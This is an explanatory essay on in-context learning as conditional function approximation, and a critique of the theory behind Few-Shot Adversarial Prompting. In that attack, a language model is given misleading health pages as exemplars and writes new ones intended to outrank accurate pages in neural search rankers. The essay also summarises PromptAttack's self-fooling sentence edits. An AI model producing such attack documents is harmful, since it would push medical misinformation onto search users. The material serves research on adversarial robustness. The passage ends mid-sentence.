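# In-context learning as conditional function approximation, and its use to justify few-shot document attacks

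## What does it mean to call a language model a conditional function approximator?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt alone, without any change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). For example, someone who wants to translate sentences or label customer reviews can put a few worked examples in the prompt, add a new case, and usually get an answer in the same pattern. The effect drew wide attention in 2020, and researchers still disagree about how it works inside the model.

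A common description of in-context learning is that the model acts as a "conditional function approximator". *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase to give a theoretical basis for an attack on search engines. The phrase covers claims of very different strength, from one that is close to a truism to one that a few hours of testing could show to be false.

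### The prompt and its parts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, and so on until there is a sentence or a document. In pre-training, the long first phase of training, an optimiser runs through a huge body of text and nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The text that a user supplies for the model to continue is the prompt. Here is one:

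```
hello → bonjour
thank you → merci
cheese → fromage
goodbye →
```

A capable model continues with "au revoir", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. The three complete lines are exemplars, each pairing an input with its output. Together they form the support set, and the number of exemplars, k, is three. A prompt with an instruction ("Translate English to French") but no exemplars is zero-shot. A prompt with one exemplar is one-shot, and one with a handful is few-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out these terms for language models. Its few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 exemplars, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens.

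### One function or many

A function assigns an output to each input. A function approximator produces outputs close to those of a target function, including for inputs whose correct outputs it was not given. *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum et al., 2018) describes ordinary supervised learning in these terms. Given observations (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = f(xᵢ) for an unknown function f, a learning algorithm returns a function g, which is judged by how closely it matches f on points held back from training. In deep learning, g is a neural network, and training searches for weights that make the error on the known pairs small. The trained network approximates a single function f. A small network trained this way to translate English words into French would have to be retrained to spell them backwards.

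A conditional function approximator takes examples as part of its input. Given a support set D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)} and a new input x, it computes F(D, x), an estimate of what the function that produced the examples would return at x. For a fixed D, F behaves like an ordinary function of x, and changing D changes that function without changing the weights. For example, changing the three outputs in the prompt above to "olleh", "uoy knaht" and "eseehc" makes "eybdoog" the right continuation for "goodbye".

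Statisticians had versions of this idea long before people began prompting language models. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes them all in a single form, in which a context c determines parameters θ(c) and the prediction is f(x; θ(c)). A medical model whose coefficients vary with the patient's age fits this form, and so does a prompted language model. The medical model's designer specified how the coefficients depend on age, whereas the language model's dependence on D is implicit in the network's computation, and how to characterize it is a research problem.

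A system of the form F(D, x) doesn't necessarily learn from D, since it could ignore it. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) counts a mapping from (D, x) to a prediction as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as D grows.

### Two loops

Meta-learning is a way to obtain such a mapping by training one system across many tasks, so that it can later learn a new task from little data. A slow outer loop runs across tasks and changes the weights, while a fast inner loop runs within one task and adapts the system to that task's examples. In some methods the inner loop changes weights too. For example, MAML, a well-known method from 2017, takes a few steps of gradient descent (small corrections to the weights that reduce the error) on each new task. In other methods the weights stay fixed during the inner loop,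 and all the adaptation happens in the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing its input. Hochreiter and colleagues had built recurrent networks of this sort by 2001.

The conditional neural process, which Garnelo and colleagues introduced, is a simple example of a conditional function approximator whose weights stay fixed when it receives new observations. One network, h, turns each observed pair into a vector, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ), and the system averages these vectors into a summary, r. A second network takes r and a new input x and returns a mean and a variance, which serve as a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. Because the average doesn't depend on order, shuffling the observations doesn't change the prediction. This isn't guaranteed for a language model, which processes its prompt as a sequence. To train the system, the researchers repeatedly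 drew a function from some family, revealed a random subset of its points, and adjusted both networks to give higher probability to the function's values at both the revealed and the hidden points.

They then tried it on images of handwritten digits, treating an image as a function from pixel position to brightness. Given one uninformative black pixel at the edge, the system returned roughly the average of all the digits in the dataset. As it received more pixels, its output moved towards the particular digit. The outer loop had supplied a general idea of what digits look like, and the inner loop narrowed it down. A Bayesian statistician would do much the same with a prior over digits, but Garnelo and colleagues stress that their system does not carry out Bayesian inference directly and that its predictions under different sets of observations need not be consistent with one another. Researchers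 are still working on this inconsistency, for instance in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026).

Kirsch and colleagues did something similar with a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They made many tasks from one set of digit images by applying a different random linear projection to the pixels and a different shuffle to the labels for each task. What the network learned depended on how many tasks it trained on. With few tasks, it memorised them all, and extra examples in the input made no difference. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, and improved only on those tasks. Past a threshold of at least 8,192 tasks, it improved with examples even on tasks it had not trained on. After training only on digits, it was given 99 labelled pictures of clothing and classified the next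 picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent on the same examples. On small colour photographs it scored 19%, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The same architecture can therefore memorise its training tasks or learn new ones from examples, depending on how it was trained, and a network that learns from examples of one kind of data can still learn very little from another kind.

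Brown and colleagues applied the two-loop picture to language models. Pre-training is the outer loop. The inner loop, which they call "in-context learning", takes place within the forward pass, the computation from input to output. They suggest that the tasks come from ordinary text rather than an explicit list, because a single document may hold a run of similar items (a column of sums, say, or a glossary) in which the earlier items help to predict the later ones. The literature does not use the loop labels consistently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the pre-trained model the inner loop and ties the prompt's examples to the outer one.

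The two loops need not work alike. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the procedure a network runs in its activations can have a different learning rate, update rule and built-in preferences from the gradient descent that produced it. We can't tell whether or how a model learns from a prompt just from knowing how it was trained.

GPT-3's results made this view attractive. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On a toy task of removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of exemplars, and rose more steeply for larger models. But GPT-3 failed on some tasks even with exemplars. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it did little better than chance.

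The trivia exemplars probably raised the score by showing the model what sort of answer to give. They consist of other questions with their answers, so the extra seven points can hardly come from newly acquired facts. Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a task from scratch (now usually called task learning) or recognises one it met in training (task recognition), and they treated the possibilities as a spectrum. They said that translation must come from pre-training, while unscrambling words or using an invented word looked more like learning something new. Sewon Min, who has run experiments on what exemplars contribute, took a firmer line in an interview in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, saying that acquiring a new ability takes gradient updates and that a prompt mainly helps the model locate abilities it already has. *The Prompt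 Report* (2024) notes that many practitioners use "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to learn a new task.

Exemplars are only one of the things in a prompt that change a model's output. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats any case in which earlier context improves later predictions as in-context learning, including working out what "it" refers to, following an instruction, playing a role and extending a time series. Word pairs like those above are a narrow special case, in which the two words on every line are related in the same way, so a model can infer the relation and apply it to a new item. A prompt can change a model's output a great deal even when there is no f to infer, so a large change is not by itself evidence that the model has inferred one.

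### Three readings of the phrase

Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, gives the most useful analysis of the phrase. Schlangen splits a prompt into an instruction, a set of exemplars (either may be missing) and a target input. Without the target, the rest of the prompt and the model together define a function that maps each possible input to what the model would return. Schlangen calls this the prompt-induced function, f̂, and distinguishes it from the intended function, f*, which the prompt's author had in mind. We can use these two functions to distinguish three claims.

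Technically, a language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and adding a sampling procedure makes it a function from sequences to sequences. This is true of every language model, including one that produces gibberish. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) takes this view and supports it with a theorem by Yun and colleagues that transformers are universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions. The theorem describes what a transformer can compute with suitable weights, not what a particular trained model will do when given three word pairs. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) comes a little closer to describing that by treating the prompt as what selects the function a transformer applies, but this kind of approximation theory still only shows what is possible.

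**Stable task.** Schlangen gives the example of asking a model for a limerick about CPUs, then for one about language models, and getting something like a limerick both times. To the extent that this relation between request and response holds steady, the model approximates the function "write a limerick about X". One can test this by varying the topic, rewording the instruction, or adding a rival instruction to the input, and checking whether the model stays on task. The claim doesn't require exemplars, and it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the function. Schlangen deliberately leaves open whether the prompt retrieves a function already latent in the model or induces a new one.

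What "approximate" means also depends on the task. In classification, there is a right label, so errors are easy to count. Schlangen puts story writing in a different class, which he calls creative-additive, because the output contains information that the input does not. Even for a summary, he suggests thinking of a set of acceptable outputs rather than one correct output. Any claim that a model approximates a writing function therefore needs a criterion for how close the approximation must be.

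The strong claim, function recovery, is that the model works out an unknown function from the exemplars. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) states the goal formally: given pairs with yᵢ = f(xᵢ) for an unknown f, the prediction at a new input should be close to f's value there. It matters that f is unknown. The French word pairs are poor evidence for function recovery because a model trained on a lot of French only has to identify that the task calls for French. Reversed spelling is slightly better evidence, and a newly invented arbitrary rule is better still.

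Function recovery can fail. *InductionBench* (2025) generated random functions on strings from very simple classes, supplied samples of inputs and outputs along with enough background to make each function learnable, and had models produce the shortest set of rules that fits. The models of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini among them, did badly. The scoring shows why fitting D and recovering f are different things: a model could reproduce every sample perfectly by listing each pair as its own rule, and would have found out nothing about the next input. (Stating a rule is also a stiffer demand than applying one, so the benchmark is a hard test of the claim.)

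Results of this kind go out of date quickly. In 2024 Schlangen pointed to the ARC puzzles as a way to test whether models use induction or retrieval, and wrote that models were not doing well on them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and requires the output for a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner reached 91.25% in December 2026. Systems built on language models can now recover unfamiliar functions from a few examples.

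*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test candidate programs for the puzzle, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In GPT-3's inner loop, by contrast, the model only takes in the exemplars and continues the text. The entry also relies on puzzles where running a wrong rule on the examples immediately shows that it is wrong.

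## What is the few-shot document attack, and what does it take from the theory?

Bigdeli and colleagues use the phrase "conditional function approximation" to justify Few-Shot Adversarial Prompting (FSAP), an attack they published in August 2025. The attacker gives a language model a few misleading web pages and has it write a new one, hoping that a search engine will rank the new page above accurate ones. This use of the model is ordinary few-shot prompting, except that the output is a whole document. The attack's success depends on a second neural network, which ranks the search results.

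### Neural ranking models and the older attacks

For a long time, search engines ranked pages mostly by how often they used the query's terms. A neural ranking model instead takes a query q and a document d and returns a relevance score, R(q, d), which the engine uses to sort the pages. It can give a high score to a page about high blood pressure when the query is about hypertension, a match that word counting would miss. Running a large network over every page would be far too slow, so engines usually fetch a pool of candidates with a faster method and then re-order them with the neural model.

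The score measures relevance, which has little to do with accuracy. A page that recommends a useless remedy can be as relevant to a question about that remedy as a page that warns against it.

The oldest way to exploit a ranking system is keyword stuffing, or repeating the query's words in a page to raise its rank. The result reads badly, and spam filters generally catch it. Attacks on neural rankers are subtler. Some replace individual words, some insert or rewrite a sentence, and some add a short string of text that raises the score. Bigdeli and colleagues had already published one of the sentence-level attacks, EMPRA, in 2024. All of these attacks make small changes to an existing document that the attacker wants to promote.

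In FSAP, a language model writes a new page and the attacker adds it to the search engine's collection, so the attack does not need an existing document to promote. Other researchers had already shown that language models can write persuasive misinformation, and Hu and colleagues had found that such misinformation can push real news down in a recommender system. Bigdeli and colleagues wanted to know how it affects search rankings.

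### What the attacker has and wants

The attacker needs only black-box access to a language model, which means sending it prompts and reading the text it returns, without seeing or changing its weights. The attacker also needs a small support set S = {(q₁, d₁), …, (qₖ, dₖ)}, where each dᵢ is a misleading document that answers the query qᵢ. The prompt contains these pairs followed by the target query q, and the model writes a document d̃ in response.

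Bigdeli and colleagues also list access to the target ranker among their assumptions, but they don't use the ranker to write the documents. The language model never receives a score and never revises a document because it ranked too low. If the prompt contains any clue about what ranks well, it must be in the exemplars, which human assessors had judged relevant, credible and wrong without regard to how a neural model would score them.

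The attack has two variants. In the same-query variant, every exemplar answers the target query, so the attacker must already have misleading pages on that topic. In the cross-query variant, the exemplars answer other queries, so the attacker can target a topic without having any misleading pages on it. Bigdeli and colleagues expect the same-query variant to stay closer to the topic and the cross-query variant to drift a little.

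The cross-query variant has the form of a conditional function approximator, F(D, x), but the same-query variant fits that form badly. Its support set is {(q, d₁), (q, d₂), (q, d₃)}, and the new input is q again. A function gives one output for each input, so three different documents for one query cannot be three points on a function. They are more like three samples from the misleading pages that people write about q, and the model has to produce a fourth. Bigdeli and colleagues write the output as a draw from a distribution that depends on the query and the exemplars. This covers both variants, but it is a looser idea than function approximation.

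They want the new document to be fluent, on topic and misleading, and they state the ranking goal as an inequality:

R(q, d̃) > max R(q, d), taken over all helpful documents d for q.

The attack document has to beat the best helpful document, and therefore all of them. A model's output varies from run to run, so Bigdeli and colleagues take the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. This is simply the probability of success. (They label it a loss, although the attacker wants it to be large.)

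### How they tested it

Most search benchmarks record only whether a document is relevant. To test FSAP, Bigdeli and colleagues needed documents that people had also judged for accuracy, so they used the Health Misinformation tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2020 collection has 46 topics, all about COVID-19 treatments, such as whether vitamin D can cure the disease. Its documents are news pages from the first four months of that year. The 2021 collection has 35 topics about treatments for various medical conditions, with documents from a general crawl of the web. Assessors had judged documents for usefulness, correctness and credibility.

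The researchers could use only topics with at least one helpful and one harmful document, which left 22 from 2020 and 27 from 2021. For each topic, they took up to ten documents of each kind.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 14.8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote the attack documents. The DeepSeek model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote one attack document for every helpful document on a topic. In the main runs, the cross-query variant used three exemplars, and the same-query variant used up to three, depending on how many harmful documents the topic had. A separate experiment varied the number of exemplars in the cross-query variant from one to ten.

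Four rankers then scored the documents. Two of them, MonoBERT and MonoT5, are established models trained for re-ranking. The other two use OpenAI embedding models to turn texts into vectors, then score each document by how similar its vector is to the query's. Many of the web pages were long, so the researchers split documents into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and gave each document the score of its highest-scoring chunk.

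Bigdeli and colleagues compared FSAP with four other ways of getting a model to write misleading text. Two rewrite or paraphrase a harmful document on the same query, and a third reverses the claims of a helpful document. The fourth, the "Liar Attack", gives the model only the query, a description of it and the side to argue for. This attack matters most for the theory because it is zero-shot and, they report, ranked about as well as FSAP. They did not try accurate or irrelevant documents as exemplars, which would have helped to show whether it matters that the exemplars are misleading.

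The design tests only the re-ordering step. Each pool held at most twenty human-written documents, and the attack documents were added directly. On the real web, a new page would first have to outrank a vast number of others to enter the pool.

### The help-defeat rate

The main measure of success is the help-defeat rate, the share of a query's helpful documents that an attack document outranks. Bigdeli and colleagues average this rate over all the attack documents that a method produced.

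Suppose a query has five helpful documents, with relevance scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.62. An attack document that scores 0.88 outranks four of them, so its help-defeat rate is 80%. A second attack document scores 0.93 and outranks all five, for a rate of 100%. The mean help-defeat rate of the two attack documents is 90%.

Only the second document meets the formal goal, though, so the probability of success is 50%. The gap between the two measures can be larger. If a query has ten helpful documents and every attack document outranks exactly nine of them, the mean help-defeat rate is 90% but the probability of success is zero. With a single helpful document, the two measures are the same. Both are reasonable to care about, since a misleading page in second place will still get readers, but a help-defeat rate of 90% does not mean that the attack document outranked every helpful document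 90% of the time.

The help-defeat rate also depends only on scores, so a harmless, accurate page could have a rate of 100%. Bigdeli and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each document to find out whether it was misleading and whether a detector would catch it.

### What the cited works show

Bigdeli and colleagues base FSAP on research on meta-learning and in-context learning, where, they write, language models "are shown to behave as conditional function approximators". They cite three works for this claim and a fourth for a Bayesian interpretation of the prompt, but none of the four appears to use the phrase. Similar wording appears elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes in-context learning as "teaching" a model to do function approximation by putting (x, y) pairs in its prompt. Bigdeli and colleagues cite neither this overview nor Schlangen's analysis,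 published the same year.

The missing phrase would hardly matter if the cited works had shown the same thing for documents, even in different words. Brown and colleagues come closest. Most of their tasks have short answers, but in one experiment they gave GPT-3 three news articles, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, and had it write the article. With these examples, GPT-3 reliably produced short news pieces, whereas given only the opening sentence of a news story, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. Around 80 people then tried to tell its articles, which averaged 200 words, from real ones, and were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was also 52% in a second test with articles of about 500 words.

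This is a precedent for few-shot document writing, and it used the same number of exemplars as FSAP's main runs. But readers judged whether each article looked human, not whether it related to its title as the three exemplars did to theirs, and it's hard to say what that relation would be beyond "a news story with this headline". The experiment also doesn't isolate what the exemplars contributed to the 52%, because the comparison articles, which people identified 86% of the time, came from a far smaller model that had no exemplars and whose output the researchers had made more random.

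*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition of in-context learning that suits document writing poorly. The model receives an input x, a set C containing the exemplars and perhaps an instruction, and a list of candidate answers Y = {y₁, …, yₘ}. It gives each candidate a score, f(yⱼ, C, x), and predicts the one with the highest score. The candidates can be labels or short phrases, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. There is no such list for a web page. If Y were every possible document, there would be too many to score, and a document sampled from the model would be very unlikely to be the one with the highest score.

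In their own experiments, Dong and colleagues compared three methods of choosing exemplars for short classification and multiple-choice questions, with eight exemplars per prompt. Average performance ranged from 34.9 to 54.4 across the methods on GPT-2, but only from 70.5 to 71.5 on Llama 3. How much the choice of exemplars matters therefore depends heavily on the model, so conclusions about one model may not hold for another. The survey also describes several rival explanations of in-context learning, including Bayesian inference and a resemblance to gradient descent. Dong and colleagues consider the mechanism unresolved and note that most of the studies behind these explanations looked at simple tasks and small models.

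The third work, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), covers only classification and multiple choice. Its main finding is that random labels in the exemplars barely hurt performance, which makes it an odd citation for the view that models approximate the function behind the exemplars. The Bayesian interpretation comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), where documents appear as training data but the predicted output is a single token. Bigdeli and colleagues call the adversarial prompt a "contextual prior", but in Xie and colleagues' account the prior comes from training, and the exemplars are the evidence that updates it.

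So "shown" is too strong, at least for documents. This doesn't undermine FSAP's measurements, because Bigdeli and colleagues use the theory only as motivation. They hypothesise that an attacker could exploit in-context learning, then try the attack. They don't derive a success rate, or any other prediction, from a property of in-context learning. They leave a theory of when such documents remain effective across queries, rankers and language models to future work.

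### The argument the attack relies on

Bigdeli and colleagues never set out their reasoning step by step. To get from the theory to the attack, one needs something like these four premises:

1. A language model can infer from a few exemplars what task it is meant to do, with its weights unchanged.
2. It can do so when the output is a whole document.
3. What it infers from documents on some topics carries over to an unrelated topic.
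4. The documents it then writes rank above helpful ones, and detectors do not flag them.

The same-query variant can do without the premise about unrelated topics. The cross-query variant needs all four.

Few people dispute that models infer tasks from exemplars, but it's less clear which task they would infer here. Suppose that the prompt contains three misleading health pages, each with its query. The pages fit the tasks "write a web page that answers the query" and "contradict the medical evidence", and they may also fit "recommend the treatment in the query". Some of the treatments in the TREC topics work and others don't, so a misleading page has to recommend the useless ones and dismiss the effective ones. A model that had inferred only "recommend the treatment" would therefore write accurate pages for some queries. To mislead on every topic, it would have to infer how the exemplars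 relate to the medical facts, which it would need to know from training because the query-document pairs don't state them. An explicit instruction to mislead would remove the ambiguity, but then the instruction would deserve much of the credit that the theory gives to the exemplars.

It is also unclear how close an approximation has to be when the output is a whole document, since thousands of quite different pages could serve as the next misleading page about a treatment. GPT-3's news articles suggest that a model can pick up a genre from three documents. FSAP also requires it to pick up a stance, and possibly a style of persuasion.

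Transfer between topics is harder when the topics are less related. Every topic in the 2020 collection concerns a treatment for COVID-19, so its exemplars share a disease, a type of question and a few months of news coverage with the target. The 2021 topics are more varied, but all are still questions about whether a treatment works. Dong and colleagues distinguish task-specific prompts, in which all the exemplars belong to one task, from cross-task prompts, in which they don't. By that standard, even the cross-query variant is task-specific. Its topics change much as the words in a translation prompt change from "cheese" to "goodbye", and few people would find that generalisation surprising. Success on these collections would be little evidence of transfer from health to, for example, election rules.

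The premise about ranking and detection concerns the rankers and detectors, not how the writer learns. Most current language models will write fluent text on a given topic however they are prompted. If rankers give high scores to fluent text that stays close to the query, an attack document could rank high even if the exemplars had no effect on it. A high help-defeat rate is therefore possible even if the theory is irrelevant. Connecting the rate to the theory would require comparing documents written with and without exemplars while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

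The argument also needs the strong reading of "conditional function approximator", function recovery. An instruction alone can keep a model on a stable task, as in the Liar Attack, so exemplars are essential only if the model recovers something from them that the attacker couldn't easily have put into words. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that it recovers the structure and rhetoric of human-written misleading pages.

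An earlier attack has been tested with the sort of comparison that would help. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, in which a model makes a small edit to a sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the model itself misclassifies it. (Bigdeli and colleagues cite a different attack of the same name, from 2022.) Xu and colleagues also appeal to few-shot inference, and their exemplars are five pairs of original and edited sentences, so each shows a well-defined operation on a short input. They ran the attack with and without these exemplars. On GPT-3.5, adding them raised the average success rate from 42.5% to 48.3%. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, it lowered the rate from 50.8% to 40.1%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model misunderstood the exemplars, because it tended to copy their layout, two sentences joined by an arrow, instead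 of making the edit.

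## Why would predicting text teach a model to learn from examples?

FSAP's argument starts from the premise that a language model can infer a task from a few exemplars. It isn't obvious why a model could do this, since pre-training only adjusts the weights to predict the next token better, and most of the text is ordinary prose, not exercises in learning from examples. Brown and colleagues suggested that models practice this skill on runs of similar items within a document. Xie and colleagues turned a related idea into a mathematical theory. To predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and inferring the task behind a set of exemplars is much the same problem.

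### One concept per document

Suppose a text contains the words "Albert Einstein was". In a short encyclopedia biography, the next word is likely to be "German", because such biographies tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. "German" is less likely in a novel. A model therefore predicts better if it infers the kind of document from the earlier text. Nobody labels the documents, so the model has to infer a latent concept, meaning an unobserved topic, style or task common to a stretch of text.

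A prompt might read "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", on separate lines. The model can process this like a real document, although it isn't one. The concept that fits best is one in which each name is followed by a nationality, so the next word is "Polish". On this account, the model learns from examples with the same ability that keeps it on topic in a biography.

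The Bayesian prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum averages the predictions under all possible concepts, weighting each by the concept's posterior, p(concept | prompt). (Xie and colleagues write an integral, since concepts can vary continuously.) By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the concept's prior times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

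For example, suppose there are only two concepts. One is a list of people and their nationalities, with a prior of 0.01. The other is ordinary prose about famous people, with a prior of 0.99. Each exemplar is ten times as likely in the list as in the prose, so it multiplies the odds of the list by ten. Suppose also that the probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" is 0.9 in the list and 0.05 in the prose.

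| Exemplars | Odds, list to prose | Posterior of the list | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 100,000 to 99 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

A few exemplars can therefore be enough to identify a task that was very unlikely beforehand, but the number needed depends on the tenfold ratio. If each exemplar were only twice as likely in the list, the posterior would be 0.07 after three exemplars and would not pass one half until the seventh.

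An exemplar that is equally likely under two concepts doesn't help the model tell them apart. For example, FSAP's exemplars do little to distinguish "recommend the treatment in the query" from "contradict the medical evidence" unless one exemplar warns against an effective treatment. So how quickly the model can identify the task depends on which exemplars the attacker has, as well as how many.

Long exemplars can carry more evidence each, because an exemplar's ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If every token is just 5% likelier under the right concept, given the tokens before it, a 10-token exemplar has a ratio of about 1.6 and a 48-token exemplar has a ratio of about 10. Tokens in the input count as well as tokens in the output. But extra length helps only if the extra tokens bear on the concept in question, and in a web page many of them may be evidence about the topic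 rather than the task. (Whether the account still works when the output is a whole document is a further problem.)

### Why training would lead to this prediction

The formula describes an ideal predictor, and the pre-training loss explains why a trained model might approximate it. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities of each token given the text so far. Suppose each document is generated by drawing a concept from a prior and then drawing tokens given that concept. The true probability of the next token is then exactly the weighted average above, so minimising the loss favours Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the model. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, conclude that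 a transformer trained on such data would make Bayesian predictions if it had enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Real training falls short of all three conditions, but in simple cases the result can be close. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of zeros and ones. For each sequence, they drew the probability of a one uniformly between 0 and 1. They then gave the model a sequence of 32 digits containing five ones, had it continue the sequence many times, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the posterior a statistician would calculate. When they started from an empty prompt, the shares were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, like the prior.

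This argument is about which prediction is best, not how a network computes it. Some researchers have compared that computation to gradient descent. The argument also supports few conclusions about unusual prompts, because training improves predictions on text that resembles the training text, and few-shot prompts often don't resemble it.

### Prompts that resemble no document

Xie and colleagues tackled this mismatch in an artificial setting where they could prove results. They modelled each document with a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The document's concept, θ, sets the probabilities of moving between states. To generate a document, they draw a concept from the prior and run its hidden Markov model for the whole document. The pre-training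 data is a mixture of these hidden Markov models, and they assume that the language model has learned this mixture perfectly.

A prompt contains n exemplars of k tokens each, with a separator such as a line break between them. All the exemplars come from one concept, θ*, and the tokens within each exemplar follow one another as they would in a training document. But the transitions from one exemplar to the next would be unusual in a training document. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". The whole prompt is therefore improbable even under θ*, and the unusual transitions could favour a wrong concept.

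The theorem requires the evidence within each exemplar to outweigh the error from the joins. For a wrong concept θ, let KLⱼ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the exemplar's jth token, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between θ* and θ. Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if, for every wrong θ,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The two terms on the right bound the errors introduced by starting each exemplar afresh and by the separator. If the condition holds, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as n grows, much as in the table, and the model's top prediction converges on the best possible one. A longer exemplar adds evidence on the left without adding error on the right. If some wrong concepts are too similar to θ* to meet the condition, the model may never rule them out, but they also predict similar outputs. Xie and colleagues prove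 that in this case, under some further assumptions, the excess error has a bound that falls roughly as 1/k.

The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many exemplars, so it gives no figure for a prompt with only three. It also assumes that θ* is one of the concepts in the training mixture, and this assumption mattered a lot in the experiments.

For those experiments, Xie and colleagues generated a dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) on it and tested them on prompts with up to 64 exemplars of 3 to 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the exemplars. When the training data had only one concept, extra exemplars made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the training data consisted of random transitions, which included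 every pair of adjacent tokens but had no underlying concepts. In-context learning therefore seems to require a mixture of concepts, at least in this setting.

The theory doesn't account for some other results. In one comparison, a 12-layer transformer answered 81% of prompts correctly and a 16-layer one 85%, although they were equally good at predicting held-out documents. The theory assumes a perfect fit to the training text, so it can't explain a difference between two models that fit that text equally well. Reordering the same four exemplars changed accuracy by 10–40%. In one setting, accuracy was lower with a few exemplars than with none, but it recovered with more. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt was distracting at first.

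In the test that matters most for FSAP, the exemplars came from concepts outside the training mixture, and in-context learning failed. This is expected from the formula, because a concept with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero however many exemplars there are. (Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might still handle some new concepts by recombining familiar parts, such as by applying a known operation like copying to a new subject.) So the theory supports task recognition, which is weaker than the function recovery that the attack's argument seems to need.

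In practice, the attack may only need the model to recognize a familiar kind of document. The web has plenty of misleading health pages, so a model trained on web text has probably learned to predict them. The three examples would then only have to show which kind of page to write. But a one-line description might do that just as well.

This is harder to test on a large language model, because nobody can list the model's concepts or their priors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) nonetheless builds on Xie and colleagues' account to model in-context learning in practical, large-scale settings. It too treats the output as the result of inference over latent concepts.

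### How quickly a few examples identify the task

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) obtained results for prompts with few exemplars, using numbers instead of words. For each prompt, they draw a task type from a finite list, such as linear functions or curves of a certain form, and then draw a particular function f of that type. The exemplars are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus some noise, and the model has to predict f at a new input. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and the true value.

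The average error, or risk, splits into two parts:

risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's prediction and the Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal Bayesian who has seen the same exemplars. Suppose the exemplars leave two equally likely values for f(x), 2 and 4. The Bayesian prediction is their mean, 3, and the posterior variance is 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has a squared error of 2.25 if the true value is 2 and 0.25 if it is 4, which averages 1.25. Of this, 0.25 is the Bayes gap, which more pre-training could remove, and 1 is the posterior variance, which only more exemplars can reduce.

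The posterior variance itself has two sources. The model may not know the type of task, and even if it does, it may not know which function of that type it faces. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that after k exemplars, uncertainty about the type adds at most

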